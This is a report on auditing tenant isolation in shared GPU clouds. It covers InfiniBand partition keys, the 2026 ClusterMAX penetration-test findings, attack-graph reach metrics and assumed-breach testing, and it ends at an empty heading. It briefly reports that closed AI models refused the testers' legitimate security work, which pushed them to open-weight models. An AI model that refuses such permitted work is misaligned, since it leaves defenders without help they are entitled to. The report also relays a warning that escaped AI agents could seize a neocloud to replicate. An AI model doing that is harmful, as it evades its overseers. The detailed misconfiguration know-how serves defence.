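Fluidstack's *Security built for high-stakes AI* offers customers an **assertion** that its infrastructure is "fully isolated at the hardware, network, and storage levels". That may well be true, but the statement alone isn't evidence of it. The page also lists a penetration test from October 2024, which predates the disclosure of two of the three toolkit flaws that ClusterMAX names. Sometimes outsiders can get only an assertion. *Corvex*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, credits the provider of that name with a long list of certificates and with isolation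 on both InfiniBand and Ethernet, but rates it "Unavailable" because it had no capacity left for them to test.

Patel and colleagues advise customers to require partition keys and the other InfiniBand keys in their contracts. A contract makes a false assertion more expensive for the operator and gives the customer a remedy, but the customer still has to discover that the assertion is false.

A good **design document** lets an auditor judge whether the separation would work if the operator built it as described. Oracle's account of its own clusters is detailed enough for that. Every device on an InfiniBand network belongs to a default partition, because the subnet manager, the software that configures the network, uses that partition to communicate with them. If tenants' hosts were full members, they could all contact each other through it, whatever other partitions they belonged to. Oracle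 therefore makes them limited members, which can communicate with full members, such as the subnet manager, but not with each other.

A document that mentions each tenant's partition but not the default partition omits half of the control. Even a complete document describes only the intended setup, and it goes out of date with the first undocumented change. Lambda starts all its private clusters from a common reference design and then customises them, so an auditor would need to know which changes apply to the cluster being audited.

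**An exported configuration** shows what the operator has told the network to do. The subnet manager's export should list every partition, its members and each member's membership type. On a tenant's adapter, the entry `0x7fff` means limited membership of the default partition, and `0xffff` means full membership. Full membership there is a serious mistake, which an auditor can find on any of 1,000 hosts with a text search.

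An export is also easy to edit, and it may be old. NVIDIA notes that the subnet manager supports backups of the network's configuration, so an operator could hand over last month's backup by accident. It's safer for the auditor to watch the operator produce the export, then compare it with that day's list of tenants. Better still, the auditor can read the partition tables the network actually uses from a sample of switches and adapters.

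A genuine, current export of the partition list can still be misleading. The subnet manager identifies partition members by a hardware number, and Oracle found that a tenant with administrator rights can change the number on its adapter. A host might then take another host's place in a partition while the list remains correct. To prevent this, Oracle recorded every number at the factory and gave the subnet manager a map of which number belongs on which switch port, so that it disables any port where the wrong number appears. An auditor should ask for this map along with the partition list.

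**A refused connection.** Here the auditor sees the control work. The test needs two tenant accounts on the same backend, both under the auditor's control:

1. Connect two hosts that belong to the same tenant. This should succeed.
2. Use the same tool to connect to a host of the other tenant, at an address known to be live. This should fail.
3. Try to list all devices on the network. The other tenant's hosts shouldn't appear.
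4. Find the record of the refusal and check which component made it.

A failure in step 2 proves little without the successful connection in step 1, since the tool may be broken. On one cluster that Nanos and colleagues tested, the tenant's own four nodes couldn't contact each other, yet the tenant could list 80 nodes on the network. A tester who had only tried to connect might have wrongly reported that the tenant was well isolated. Step 4 matters because a firewall on the target host can also refuse a connection, and an intruder who controlled that host could turn the firewall off.

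An operator can prepare for this test by carefully choosing the hosts for the auditor's two accounts, so the auditor should choose them instead, or at least pick from a list. The test also covers only one pair of hosts at one moment, and a cluster of 1,000 hosts has almost 500,000 pairs. The exported configuration covers every pair but doesn't prove that the network enforces it. The two work best together, because the export shows that the rule is the same everywhere, and a few refused connections on different switches show that the equipment applies it.

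**Months of logs** can reveal mistakes made after a one-time test, since a mistake can happen whenever a tenant arrives or leaves. Oracle's switches notify the subnet manager when they drop a packet with the wrong partition key, and Oracle investigates the alerts. Its control plane also periodically compares its own records with the subnet manager's configuration. An auditor with access to such records could pick twenty tenant departures at random and check how long each tenant's hosts stayed in the old partition.

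Administrators who can change the network may also be able to delete its logs, so copies should go to a system they don't control. NVIDIA requires audit logs to be kept for only 30 days and ClusterMAX for 90, so an auditor who visits once a year may find that most of the year's logs have been deleted.

An empty log of refusals could mean that nobody tried to cross a boundary or that the notifications were off. The auditor can find out which by checking whether the log shows their own refused connection at the minute they tried it. But the log can't show that the operator gave two tenants the same partition key by mistake, because the switches would have had no reason to drop traffic between them. To find that mistake, the auditor has to compare the history of partition changes with the history of which tenants rented which hosts.

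## What testers found inside rented GPU clusters in 2026

SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the ClusterMAX ratings, tested rented GPU clusters from April to July 2026 and examined security much more closely than before. Nanos and colleagues report extensive tests of 32 clusters from 25 providers, and lighter tests of single machines from other providers. They could see information about other customers on some clusters, and on one they could run their own code in another customer's environment.

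### What the testers did

The testers had the same access as an ordinary customer. As in 2025, they started by comparing software versions with published minimums. They then moved on to full security audits, which they gave the providers for free. Every weakness they found was either a wrong setting or a flaw that was already public, and some of these flaws had been public for more than three years.

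Closed AI models refused much of the work, so the testers wrote most of their demonstration code by hand or with open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4. Anyone can download those models, so an intruder with ordinary skills could probably have done the same.

The testers told every provider what they had found and allowed 90 days for repairs. No provider missed the deadline, although in some cases the testers accepted written confirmation of a repair instead of checking it themselves.

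### What the operators had trusted

Most of the weaknesses in the testers' list exposed metadata, meaning information about other tenants' machines and work. Each of them depended on something the operator had trusted without checking:

| Weakness | What the operator relied on |
|---|---|
| Management network open to tenants | Tenants not looking for other servers' BMCs |
| No virtual networks separating tenants on the frontend | Firewall rules alone |
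| Missing or wrong InfiniBand keys | Every host on the backend behaving properly |
| Storage that didn't enforce access by role | Customers opening only their own volumes |
| Storage reachable from the physical network beneath the customers' virtual one | Customers staying inside the virtual network |
| Monitoring credentials that could read everything | The dashboard hiding other tenants' data |

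The testers also broke out of containers and virtual machines on shared servers, read other tenants' data, and found at least one server whose BlueField card was open to the host. The exposed customers included banks, telecoms companies, universities, AI laboratories and a national intelligence agency.

### The single-mistake rule

Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if a single mistake, whether an unpatched flaw or a wrong setting, can immediately expose another tenant's data, including metadata.

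The rule is useful even for a cluster with no known faults, because an auditor can suppose that one control has failed and ask what still separates the tenants.

Applied strictly, however, the rule would fail almost every shared cluster. The testers' list of bad designs includes virtual machines on shared hardware, which they consider risky, though less so than containers. Tenants who share a switch also depend on its software. The rule therefore works better for comparing designs than for passing or failing them.

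The rule is also narrower than zero trust because it covers only harm to other tenants. A cluster can satisfy it even if a single stolen credential opens all twenty of one company's projects.

### Two backend networks that trusted every host

On one InfiniBand network, the provider had created a new partition for the testers but left the default partition active. It had also failed to set the key that protects sensitive requests to the subnet administrator, the service that holds the network's records. When the testers queried those records, they received 532 hostnames and endpoints, including some hostnames that identified other customers.

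The testers stopped there and told the provider to delete the default partition key and change the other one. They showed that one customer could find out who else was on the network, but not that the customer could have taken over any of the 532 endpoints. An intruder could still use the list of names and addresses to choose a target.

The provider had set up a partition for the testers but had not applied Oracle's restriction on the default partition. Someone who checked only for the testers' partition would have approved the network.

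In the second case, the testers could list 80 nodes on the cluster, although their own four couldn't contact each other. Their nodes were correctly placed in an isolated partition, but they were also full members of the default partition, which contained every node on the network. The provider also hadn't set a management key.

The provider said it had rushed to hand over the machines before finishing its production checks. That's a reasonable excuse for the broken connection between the four nodes, but it's less convincing for the isolation fault, because the other nodes were already on the same network. Nanos and colleagues don't say whether paying customers were using those other nodes.

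The provider had also configured shared administrator access across the nodes of the same cluster, and confirmed that its infrastructure key could log in to all of them without a password. Anyone who stole that key would have had full control of every host.

This breaks the single-mistake rule if the provider's key also opened other customers' nodes, because a theft would then have exposed them all. A theft would have harmed only one tenant if the key was limited to the testers' nodes. The setup falls short of zero trust in either case, since the key gives the same access to every host regardless of what the task requires.

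### A dashboard that hid data its credential could read

Another provider gave the testers a dashboard in Grafana, a program that displays measurements as charts. It should have shown only their four nodes, but it also showed someone else's machine. The provider corrected the display.

The testers then found that the dashboard got its data using an access token for Prometheus, the database that stored the measurements. That token could read every tenant's logs and measurements, and the dashboard left out the other tenants' results. When the testers queried the database directly, they received results for every tenant.

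The information included how busy each GPU was, how much space each directory used, the names of projects in the job queue, and the number of requests to AI models. It also covered the provider's firewalls and switches, and the customers of companies that resold its GPUs. A competitor could use this data to learn when a laboratory was training a model and roughly how large the run was. The national intelligence agency was among the tenants whose data the token gave access to.

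The provider's first repair changed what the customer saw but left the excessive access in place, so a customer who tested only the dashboard would have concluded that the problem was gone. Under zero trust, the database would check each query and let a tenant's token retrieve only that tenant's records, whatever query the dashboard sent.

### From visible names to running code

The most serious case began with metadata as well. A provider used vCluster's software in its Shared Nodes mode, which puts different tenants' containers on the same machines. The testers could see other tenants' project names and details of the physical hosts, so they investigated further and found three more faults:

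- The software on the cluster was more than two years out of date.
- The provider hadn't properly enforced a network policy that blocks traffic by default.
- The kubelet, the program that starts and manages containers on each node, was reachable from the public internet.

These faults created three possible ways for one tenant to steal another's credentials and run code in its environment. The testers built a demonstration of one in an afternoon. They asked the provider to set up a second account for them and attacked that instead of a real customer's.

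One of the real customers on the same machines was a company that sold access to open AI models, including through OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services. An intruder might have been able to read its users' prompts and change the answers. Even users who had never rented a GPU could have been harmed, because a changed answer could have put malicious code on their computers if they had connected the service to a coding agent that runs commands without asking.

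These faults were dangerous mainly because tenants shared machines. If each tenant had used separate nodes on its own network, the same outdated software would have mostly endangered that tenant. Each fault looks modest when listed separately, and an audit might have marked the old software for a routine update.

### A virtual machine around a failed container

At several providers, the testers' harmless program escaped its container through a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit that NVIDIA had already fixed. The program gained administrator rights on the machine running the container, but that machine was virtual, so the program didn't control the physical server or any other virtual machines on it.

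This is the testers' example of a layered design. The operators had made the same kind of mistake as the provider with the two-year-old software, but an intruder would have needed a second flaw to reach another tenant. This protection depends on giving each tenant its own virtual machine, because the escape would have exposed both tenants if their containers had shared one.

These virtual machines limited what the first failure exposed, but the testers didn't try to break out of them, so the case doesn't show how well they would have resisted an attack. This second layer can't be assumed to be unbreakable, because the testers list breakouts from virtual machines among their other results.

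### How the providers responded

Many providers cooperated. The intelligence agency's exposure was fixed within a week, and the testers verified the fix. The provider with the shared machines needed months of reminders before it fixed the problem, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations.

Other providers were slow, didn't answer or became confrontational. In those cases SemiAnalysis told their investors and their current and prospective customers. That was probably effective, but it also shows how much commercial pressure SemiAnalysis can put on the companies it rates.

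One provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a sentence about visible endpoints, because it could damage the brand. The team said engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. The provider also disputed the date of the test, which SemiAnalysis corrected from December to November. SemiAnalysis kept the finding, and the provider apparently did not dispute the fault itself.

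vCluster replied publicly to the case involving its software. It confirmed that the provider had configured the software against its advice, and said that it had helped the provider move to a better design before SemiAnalysis published. vCluster sells the design it recommends, and blaming the operator protects its product, so its account of the cause isn't disinterested. It is still useful confirmation from a second company that the cluster was set up this way.

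The testers also asked how providers learn about flaws. Only a handful had an automated system for following security bulletins, while the others mostly patched on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often. The testers knew of only one neocloud, Together, that paid outsiders for reporting flaws.

### How far the results can be generalised

The tests are good evidence that these failures happen at commercial GPU clouds, but they don't establish how often. Nanos and colleagues don't say how many of the 25 providers had each fault, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from their account. They write "most neoclouds" in their headline, but the cases they describe don't show that it was a majority.

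Even a count of the providers with each fault would leave a lot of uncertainty. If one of the 25 had a particular fault, and the 25 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all providers with that fault would run from 0.1% to 20%. They weren't a random sample, because the providers supplied the clusters. Most had a good reason to hand over their best work, which would make the tests understate the problem. But a hurried handover can produce faults that the provider would have caught before a normal customer arrived.

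The August article doesn't name the providers in the serious cases, so outsiders can't check them and customers can't tell whether they were exposed. In an earlier SemiAnalysis publication, *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) report that FPT Smart Cloud and Radiant (formerly Ori) had set partition and subnet administrator keys incorrectly. They tested both providers in the autumn of 2025. The test whose month is disputed also took place in 2025, so at least one of the InfiniBand cases in the August article may be older than the April to July round.

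SemiAnalysis has commercial interests here too, since it sells research and consulting to the industry and alarming findings attract readers. Scott (2026), in *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave*, reports that SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel has disclosed a personal investment in Fluidstack, one of the rated providers. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, as Fluidstack lost its Gold rating in September and is now listed as "Unavailable".

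Vendors have described the results less carefully than the testers did. Hedgehog, which sells networking for GPU clouds, claims in *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't* that the failures are "happening widely". That may be true, but the tests can't support it without a count.

### Medals and the earlier rounds

The full report, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), followed on 23 September 2026. It rates 77 of the 323 providers tracked. Only 19 received a medal, from Bronze to Platinum. The August article describes extensive tests at 25 providers, so roughly two-thirds of the ratings seem to rest on lighter tests or on analysis of the business.

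SemiAnalysis awards its medals on ten criteria, and security is only one of them, so a medal alone doesn't show that a provider is secure. Nebius joined CoreWeave at Platinum in this round, and Scott attributes its promotion to a reliability test. The testers caused a fault in a rack of NVIDIA chips, and Nebius's system restored the affected server in 8 hours and 40 minutes without human help. That's valuable to someone running a long training job, but the test didn't measure whether another customer could read the job's data.

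Azure shows the same gap. It was rated Gold when Nanos and colleagues found that the NVIDIA driver in the environments they tested was below the minimum secure version. Azure has since dropped to Silver, though the summary of the ratings doesn't link the downgrade to the driver.

Providers still use the medals to advertise security. In *SemiAnalysis's Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating*, CoreWeave announces its medal and then claims to set "the industry standard for security". CoreWeave gave a better reason to trust it in a press release about the 2025 round, saying the ratings report had credited it with penetration tests specific to InfiniBand. Customers can ask to see the test results.

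The earlier rounds relied more on paperwork. In March 2025, SemiAnalysis faulted its lowest-rated providers for lacking basic certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*. The second round covered 84 providers in August and September 2025 and added a list of security criteria. The 2026 audits took about twice as long and covered less than a third as many providers.

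Testers found more failures in 2026 because they looked for them, so the results don't show that GPU clouds became less secure. The number of medals isn't a reliable measure of change either. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* lists 37 for the second round, almost twice as many as in September 2026, but SemiAnalysis deliberately made its standards stricter between the two counts.

### Later accounts from customers and victims

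Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded to the August article by warning that AI agents which escape control could try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. He called on companies with strong cybersecurity models to help neoclouds defend themselves.

Intruders have broken into AI infrastructure companies since then. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a break-in at Lightning AI and another at Fireworks that affected Uber and the software companies Cursor and Notion. Neither is evidence of poor tenant isolation unless investigators trace it to that, because an intruder could also have used a stolen password or a poisoned software package.

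The closest thing to independent support comes from a buyer, Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that he evaluated several leading neoclouds and found only one he would trust with customers' work. Wendell wrote that some "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms". He didn't publish any tests or name the providers he rejected. Databricks is a customer of Nebius, which Prior takes to be the one he trusted, so Wendell has a reason to defend that choice. But he was deciding where to put his own customers' data, and he complained about the same weakness SemiAnalysis had found from inside the clusters.

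## How to measure how far an intruder could get

Testers obtained a list of 532 endpoints on one provider's InfiniBand network, but the list doesn't show how many of them an intruder could have taken over. An operator can estimate a number like this without attacking anything, by mapping which machines and accounts give access to which others and then counting those an intruder could reach from a given starting point.

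### The cluster as a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines or arrows, called edges. In a graph of a cluster, the nodes are machines, accounts, services and data stores. An arrow from A to B means that someone who controls A can take over B or read it.

An intruder who reads a file containing an administrator's key can take over the administrator's account, and then every machine that accepts the key. Reading a checkpoint, by contrast, lets the intruder steal it but get no further. The map therefore needs an arrow from the key file to the account, even though no network cable connects them.

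The reach from a foothold *s* is the share of the other machines that the intruder can take over, directly or through a chain of takeovers:

R(*s*) = machines the intruder can take over from *s* ÷ all machines other than *s*

A program can calculate this quickly. It marks every machine one step from *s*, then every machine one step from those, and stops when it finds nothing new. The same formula works for data if the program counts checkpoints instead of machines. An older measure, the network compromise percentage, adds up the scores of the compromised hosts instead of counting them. It comes to 51.23% in an example in *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (2020).

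An operator doesn't know where an intruder will start, so it can also take an average over all footholds, weighting each by its likelihood *p*(*s*):

Average reach = sum of *p*(*s*) × R(*s*) over all footholds

### A cluster of 128 nodes

Suppose 8 tenants have 16 nodes each, and an intruder controls one node. The cautious assumption is that the intruder can take over any node they can contact.

| Network design | Other nodes exposed | Reach |
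|---|---|---|
| Flat, with no separation | 127 of 127 | 100% |
| One partition per tenant | 15 of 127 | 11.8% |
| One partition per four-node job | 3 of 127 | 2.4% |

Every node in this cluster is in the same position, so the average reach equals the reach from any one of them. The two differ if some footholds give an intruder more access. Suppose one intrusion in twenty starts on an administrator's workstation that can log in to all 128 nodes. The average is then 16.2% with tenant partitions (0.95 × 11.8% + 0.05 × 100%) and 7.2% with job partitions. Moving to job partitions cuts the reach from a node by four-fifths but the average by only a little over half. The workstation accounts for more than two-thirds of the remaining 7.2%, so the operator should probably work on it next.

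The "one in twenty" is a guess, and an operator could guess lower to get a better score. A report should therefore give the highest reach from any single foothold as well as the average.

### Why counting direct connections isn't enough

The simplest published score counts only direct connections. *How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) defines "segmentedness" as the share of all pairs of machines that the network's policy forbids from communicating. The score ranges from 0 for a flat network to 1 for a network with no permitted connections. The 128-node cluster with tenant partitions scores 0.882, which is 1 minus its reach of 11.8%.

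The score's main advantage is that estimating it takes few tests. Dube shows that testing 97 randomly chosen pairs estimates the score to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, however large the network is.

That margin is wide for a cluster described as well segmented. With four-node partitions, 2.4% of pairs can connect, and about one sample in ten would contain no working connection. For such a sample, Dube's method would put the share of connected pairs below 1.5% with 95% certainty, which is too low. The method assumes in advance that about 1% of pairs can connect. Without that assumption, 97 failed connections support only an upper limit of about 3%.

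More seriously, the score ignores chains of takeovers, as Dube acknowledges. Suppose the operator of the 128-node cluster adds a monitoring server that exchanges traffic with every node. This adds 128 permitted pairs, and segmentedness falls only from 0.882 to 0.868. But an intruder who can take over the monitoring server can now get from any node to any other, so the reach rises from 11.8% to 100%. A sample of 97 pairs would be very unlikely to detect the change.

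Something similar happened in two real networks. Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, studied a university network with 300 hosts and a care organisation's network with 238. They built one graph of each network as if it were flat, and another from the firewall rules that divided it into small segments. Then they compared the two:

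| Measure | University | Care organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted connections, flat | 90,000 | 56,644 |
| Permitted connections, segmented | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Fall in direct connections per host | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Fall in pairs connected by any chain | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Average steps between connected hosts, segmented | 2.14 | 2.17 |

After segmentation, an average host in the university could contact about 13 others directly, but chains of permitted connections still linked about 94% of all pairs of hosts. Basta and colleagues attribute the difference between the organisations to the university having more shared management services, such as backup and the directory of user accounts, which connect to almost everything. In a GPU cluster, the scheduler, monitoring and storage are the same kind of hub.

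The 94% is a worst case because it assumes an intruder can take over every host along the chain. For the university, Basta and colleagues also built an attack graph that includes the known flaws a scanner found on each host. Segmentation cut the number of shortest attack paths from about 1.6 million to 3,455. But the easiest attack still took two steps, and the estimated risk of compromise fell by only 20% on average, because the flaws remained.

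The paper's summary reports improvements of 60% to 90%, which is fair for many of its measures but not for the number of hosts within an intruder's reach. The paper's largest figure, a 99.9% cut in exposure, depends on counting all 65,535 possible ports as open between every pair of hosts in the flat network. One of the four authors works for ditno, which sells this kind of segmentation. Nobody checked the results by attacking either network.

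### Weighting each step by its difficulty

Counting every permitted connection as a takeover exaggerates the danger of some connections. A remote login service gives an intruder with a stolen password full use of a machine, while a database port usually doesn't. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (Tyagi and Murugesan, 2025) therefore gives each service a probability that an intruder can use it to move to another machine, such as 0.9 for remote desktop and 0.2 for a database. The method multiplies the probabilities along a chain of connections and combines alternative chains as if they were independent.

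One average of the intruder's reach treats every foothold as equally likely and weights each takeover by its probability. The other, the "blast-radius estimate", also counts the machine where the intruder starts. If every takeover were certain to succeed, the 128-node cluster with tenant partitions would score 11.8% on the first and 12.5% on the second, so anyone comparing two clusters should check that both reports use the same average.

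The probabilities are judgements, and the result can be very sensitive to how the method uses them. In one example, an intruder goes from a workstation through a web server to a database, and Tyagi and Murugesan put the chance of success at about 0.02. Under their formal rules, which treat the first step as certain, the chance would be 0.2. Both work for ColorTokens, which sells segmentation software. They support the method with small worked examples and one observation from a customer's network, but they don't compare it with real intrusions.

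Multiplying the chances of success for each step in an attack assumes that the steps are independent, which is false when a single stolen credential works for more than one of them. If two steps each have a 10% chance of success, multiplying gives 1%, but the chance is 10% if the same stolen key opens both.

### How many controls have to fail

A second quantity is the smallest number of distinct controls that must fail before an intruder at foothold *s* can reach asset *a*. A control that guards several steps counts once, so this quantity accounts for shared keys directly, without needing probabilities.

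Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, developed a measure of this kind that counts how many different unknown software flaws an intruder would need. In their example, an outsider can contact a web server that also runs the remote login program SSH. A firewall protects a second machine, which runs SSH too. Neither machine has a known flaw, so a scanner would report nothing. But the outsider could use one unknown flaw in SSH to take over the web server and then the second machine, so the count is 1. If the web server accepts SSH connections only from approved addresses, the outsider needs a second flaw, and the count rises to 2.

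The 128-node cluster can be analysed in the same way. Suppose an intruder on one tenant's node wants to take over another tenant's node:

| Design | What has to fail | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Flat network, where nodes accept each other's logins | Nothing | 0 |
| One partition per tenant, with the same logins | The partition settings | 1 |
| One partition per tenant, and a separate login key for each tenant | The partition settings and the other tenant's key | 2 |
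| As above, plus job partitions, but one operator key opens the partition controller and every node | The operator's key | 1 |

The last design has the most barriers and, while everything works, the lowest reach, at 2.4%. If an intruder steals the operator's key and can use it from their foothold, they can remove every partition and log in to every node, which raises the reach to 100%. Adding a hundred partitions wouldn't raise the count above 1 as long as the same key controls them all.

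The testers' single-mistake rule in effect requires a count of at least 2 between any tenant and another tenant's data. An operator can learn more than the count shows by treating each control in the model as broken, one at a time, and recalculating how far an intruder could get. Sorting the controls by the resulting reach shows which single failures would do the most damage.

The count treats all failures as equally likely, so two weak passwords look safer than one well-protected key. Wang and colleagues accept this because they assume nobody can measure how likely an unknown flaw is.

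### Why the exact count is hard to calculate

Route-planning software finds the shortest route quickly by storing only the best way to each junction. This method fails when different steps share controls. Suppose an intruder can reach a login server by stealing either key A or both keys B and C, and needs both B and C to get from there to the checkpoints. The method would keep only the route through A, because it takes one key to reach the login server, but the intruder would then need B and C as well, for a total of three. Stealing B and C at the start takes only two keys for the whole route.

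A program therefore has to keep track of combinations of failed controls, and 30 controls have more than a billion combinations. This is known as the minimum label path problem. Each edge has a label, here the control that guards it, and the aim is to find a path with the fewest different labels. *Approximation algorithms and hardness results for labeled connectivity problems*, by Hassin, Monnot and Segev, studies a version in which each label has a weight, which could represent how hard a control is to defeat.

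Finding the path with the fewest labels is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *On Efficient Data Transfers Across Geographically Dispersed Datacenters* (2019) shows why with a proof that can be pictured as a corridor of locked doors, each of which several different keys can open. Choosing the fewest keys that open every door is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, and a program that could always find the path with the fewest labels could solve it too. Simple layouts don't necessarily help. *How to navigate through obstacles?* (2017) proves that a close relative of the problem, with labels on the points, stays hard even on graphs that are almost as simple as trees.

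An operator mainly needs to know whether one failure is enough, or perhaps two, and rarely needs the exact number. With 200 controls, a program can test single failures by disabling each control in turn and running 200 ordinary searches, or it can test all 19,900 pairs. Wang and colleagues show that checking up to a small, fixed number of failures is manageable even on large graphs, although the work grows quickly as that number rises.

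They also adapt the shortest-path method for networks where related flaws are mostly confined to one host or a small group. That suits a cluster with separate keys for each tenant, but not one with a master key. In *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues look for efficient estimates and point out that the original measure also assumes a complete attack graph. Even without a complete graph, any path an auditor finds sets an upper limit on the true count, so if a path needs two controls to fail, the count is at most two.

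A defender also needs to find the fewest kinds of attack to block so that no path remains. *Solving the minimum labeling global cut problem by mathematical programming* (2019) traces this problem to early work on attack graphs.

### What the map needs

An accurate map of a cluster needs information from several places:

- **Rules.** These include firewall rules, partition tables, Kubernetes policies and the settings of network cards. They show which connections the operator permits.
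- **Credentials.** The operator has to list which keys and tokens each machine holds and what each of them opens. This is probably the hardest input to collect, because engineers copy keys into scripts and forget them.
- **Services and flaws.** A permitted connection is of little use to an intruder if nothing is listening at the other end. Tyagi and Murugesan draw an edge only if the policy permits the connection and a service is listening, but a service that is off today may be on tomorrow.
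- **Observed traffic.** Traffic records can reveal connections that the rules were supposed to block, and show which permissions nobody uses.

Observed traffic can't replace the rules, because an intruder can use a connection that nobody has used before. Dube tested his estimator on networks that Cisco's sensors had recorded over several days. Even in the densest network, which had 1,447 machines, only 10.2% of pairs had communicated, and in most networks the figure was well below 5%. He points out that recovery routes and rarely used management ports can be open without carrying traffic in so short a period.

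Suppose every tenant in the 128-node cluster runs only four-node jobs for a week. The traffic records would show each node contacting three others, an apparent reach of 2.4%, even if the network were completely flat. The records may also miss InfiniBand traffic altogether.

Comparing permitted connections with used ones still helps the operator find connections to remove. If the rules let a job contact 15 neighbours and it has contacted only 3, the operator can check whether it needs the other 12.

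### What a missing edge does to the result

A missing edge can make the calculated reach too low and the number of required failures too high, so an incomplete map tends to make the cluster look more secure than it is. If the map of the 128-node cluster omits one two-way link between two tenants, the true reach from their nodes is 31 of 127, or 24.4%, instead of 11.8%. If it omits a master key, the true reach may be 100%. Including edges that don't exist causes the opposite error, which wastes money but is safer.

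Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, measured how badly this can go wrong. They used MulVAL, which Basta and colleagues later used for the university. They gave it the configuration of eight fictitious organisations with 199 machines and the results of a vulnerability scan. Two teams of Swedish defence specialists then attacked the machines for 48 hours using public tools.

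| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Fully taken over by the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Possible to take over | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Impossible to take over | 119 | 34 (29%) |

The attackers were more than three times as likely to succeed against a machine that MulVAL had predicted was safe as against one it had predicted they could take over. In all 34 takeovers that MulVAL failed to predict, they used a flaw that the scanner had missed. Adding those flaws by hand corrected only seven predictions, because MulVAL also modeled a remote attack as giving the intruder an ordinary account instead of full control. After Sommestad and Sandström corrected both errors, the tool predicted all 40 successful takeovers.

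The attackers didn't take over 74 of the machines the tool had marked "possible", but this is weaker evidence against the tool, since they might have taken over more of them with another week. The test also covered only one tool, in 2012, on machines with unusually old software. But the search algorithm wasn't the main problem, and a better one wouldn't have found a flaw that was missing from the input.

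It therefore makes sense to calculate an intruder's reach in a cluster twice. The first calculation includes only takeovers that known flaws and credentials make possible, and the second treats every permitted connection as a possible takeover. Reporting a range such as "3% to 12%" is more honest than reporting either number alone, provided that the list of permissions and credentials is complete. Live attack tests can check the map by trying steps that it shows as impossible.

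### Low reach without zero trust

Zero trust requires low reach, but what counts as low depends on what the job needs. A job that runs on all 128 nodes may need to control all of them. If a four-node job gives an intruder access to another hundred nodes, the operator has granted access that the job doesn't need, which violates least privilege.

A perimeter design can also have low reach. An operator could put each four-node job in its own partition and let every job use the same storage account. An intruder on one node could then take over only 2.4% of the other nodes but read 100% of the checkpoints. Calculating reach for data as well as machines would expose this problem.

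Some failures don't show up in either calculation. *Zero Trust Implementation in the Emerging Technologies Era* (Weinberg and Cohen, 2024) lists continuous authentication, least privilege and continuous monitoring alongside fine segmentation, and a map made on one day shows only part of this. Suppose two clusters both limit a job to its own four nodes and its own checkpoints. In the first, the job's credential never expires and nobody checks the condition of the machine using it. In the second, the credential stops working when the job ends, and the storage gateway refuses requests from a machine running unexpected software. The two maps can be identical while the job is running normally. A week later, a thief who copied the credential can still open the checkpoints in the first cluster but not in the second.

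## How to run an attack test that starts inside the cluster

An operator can check a map of an intruder's predicted reach by giving testers a foothold inside the cluster and seeing how far they get. A test that starts from the internet mostly covers the boundary. If the boundary holds, the testers never reach the checks behind it, so a cluster that relies on a well-guarded perimeter can pass as easily as one with a zero trust design.

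In August 2026, CISA published the results of two tests in which its red team, the testers who play the attackers, used nearly identical methods against two organisations at once. At one of them, a water utility, defenders isolated three compromised computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). The utility would have passed if the test had ended there. But the testers then switched to an assumed breach and carried on from inside, as Security Magazine's *Red Team Discoveries Support Organizations in Assessing Risk* (2026) explains. They gained full control of the domain, the system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). They also got into every employee's cloud email, but the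 defenders blocked an attempt to reach the network that controls the utility's equipment.

### Five places to start

A foothold stands in for a break-in that has already happened. The operator grants it openly, so the testers don't spend weeks getting in. Five footholds cover most of what can go wrong in a GPU cluster:

| Foothold | Intrusion it stands for | What the testers try to reach |
|---|---|---|
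| An ordinary job | A poisoned software package in a training run | Another project's checkpoint; administrator rights on the job's own host |
| Administrator rights on a tenant's host | A malicious tenant, or an intruder who has taken over the host | Another tenant's host; the host's DPU; the management network |
| A researcher's account | A stolen laptop or login | Projects the researcher doesn't work on; control of the scheduler |
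| A monitoring service | A flaw in a tool that connects to every node | Control of the nodes it monitors; other tenants' records |
| A provider administrator's account | A bribed or impersonated employee | Tenants' data, firmware or logs, without a second person's approval |

An operator that can test only one foothold should probably choose administrator rights on a tenant's host. On rented bare metal, every customer has those rights from the first day, so this foothold requires no break-in. The next choice should be the foothold with the highest reach on the operator's map, often the monitoring service.

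The provider administrator's account needs a different standard. Administrators have to be able to change a lot, so being able to reach many machines isn't a failure in itself. The design fails if one person can take an action that the policy reserves for two, or can erase the only record of that action.

If the same people test several footholds, they should start with the least powerful and work upwards, because testers who have seen the switch settings as an administrator can't forget them when they later test as an ordinary job. The operator should withdraw each foothold before granting the next.

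The operator should also create the footholds through its normal process for new customers and let the testers pick the hosts from a full list. Otherwise the test may cover only the best-configured nodes.

### Targets and stopping rules

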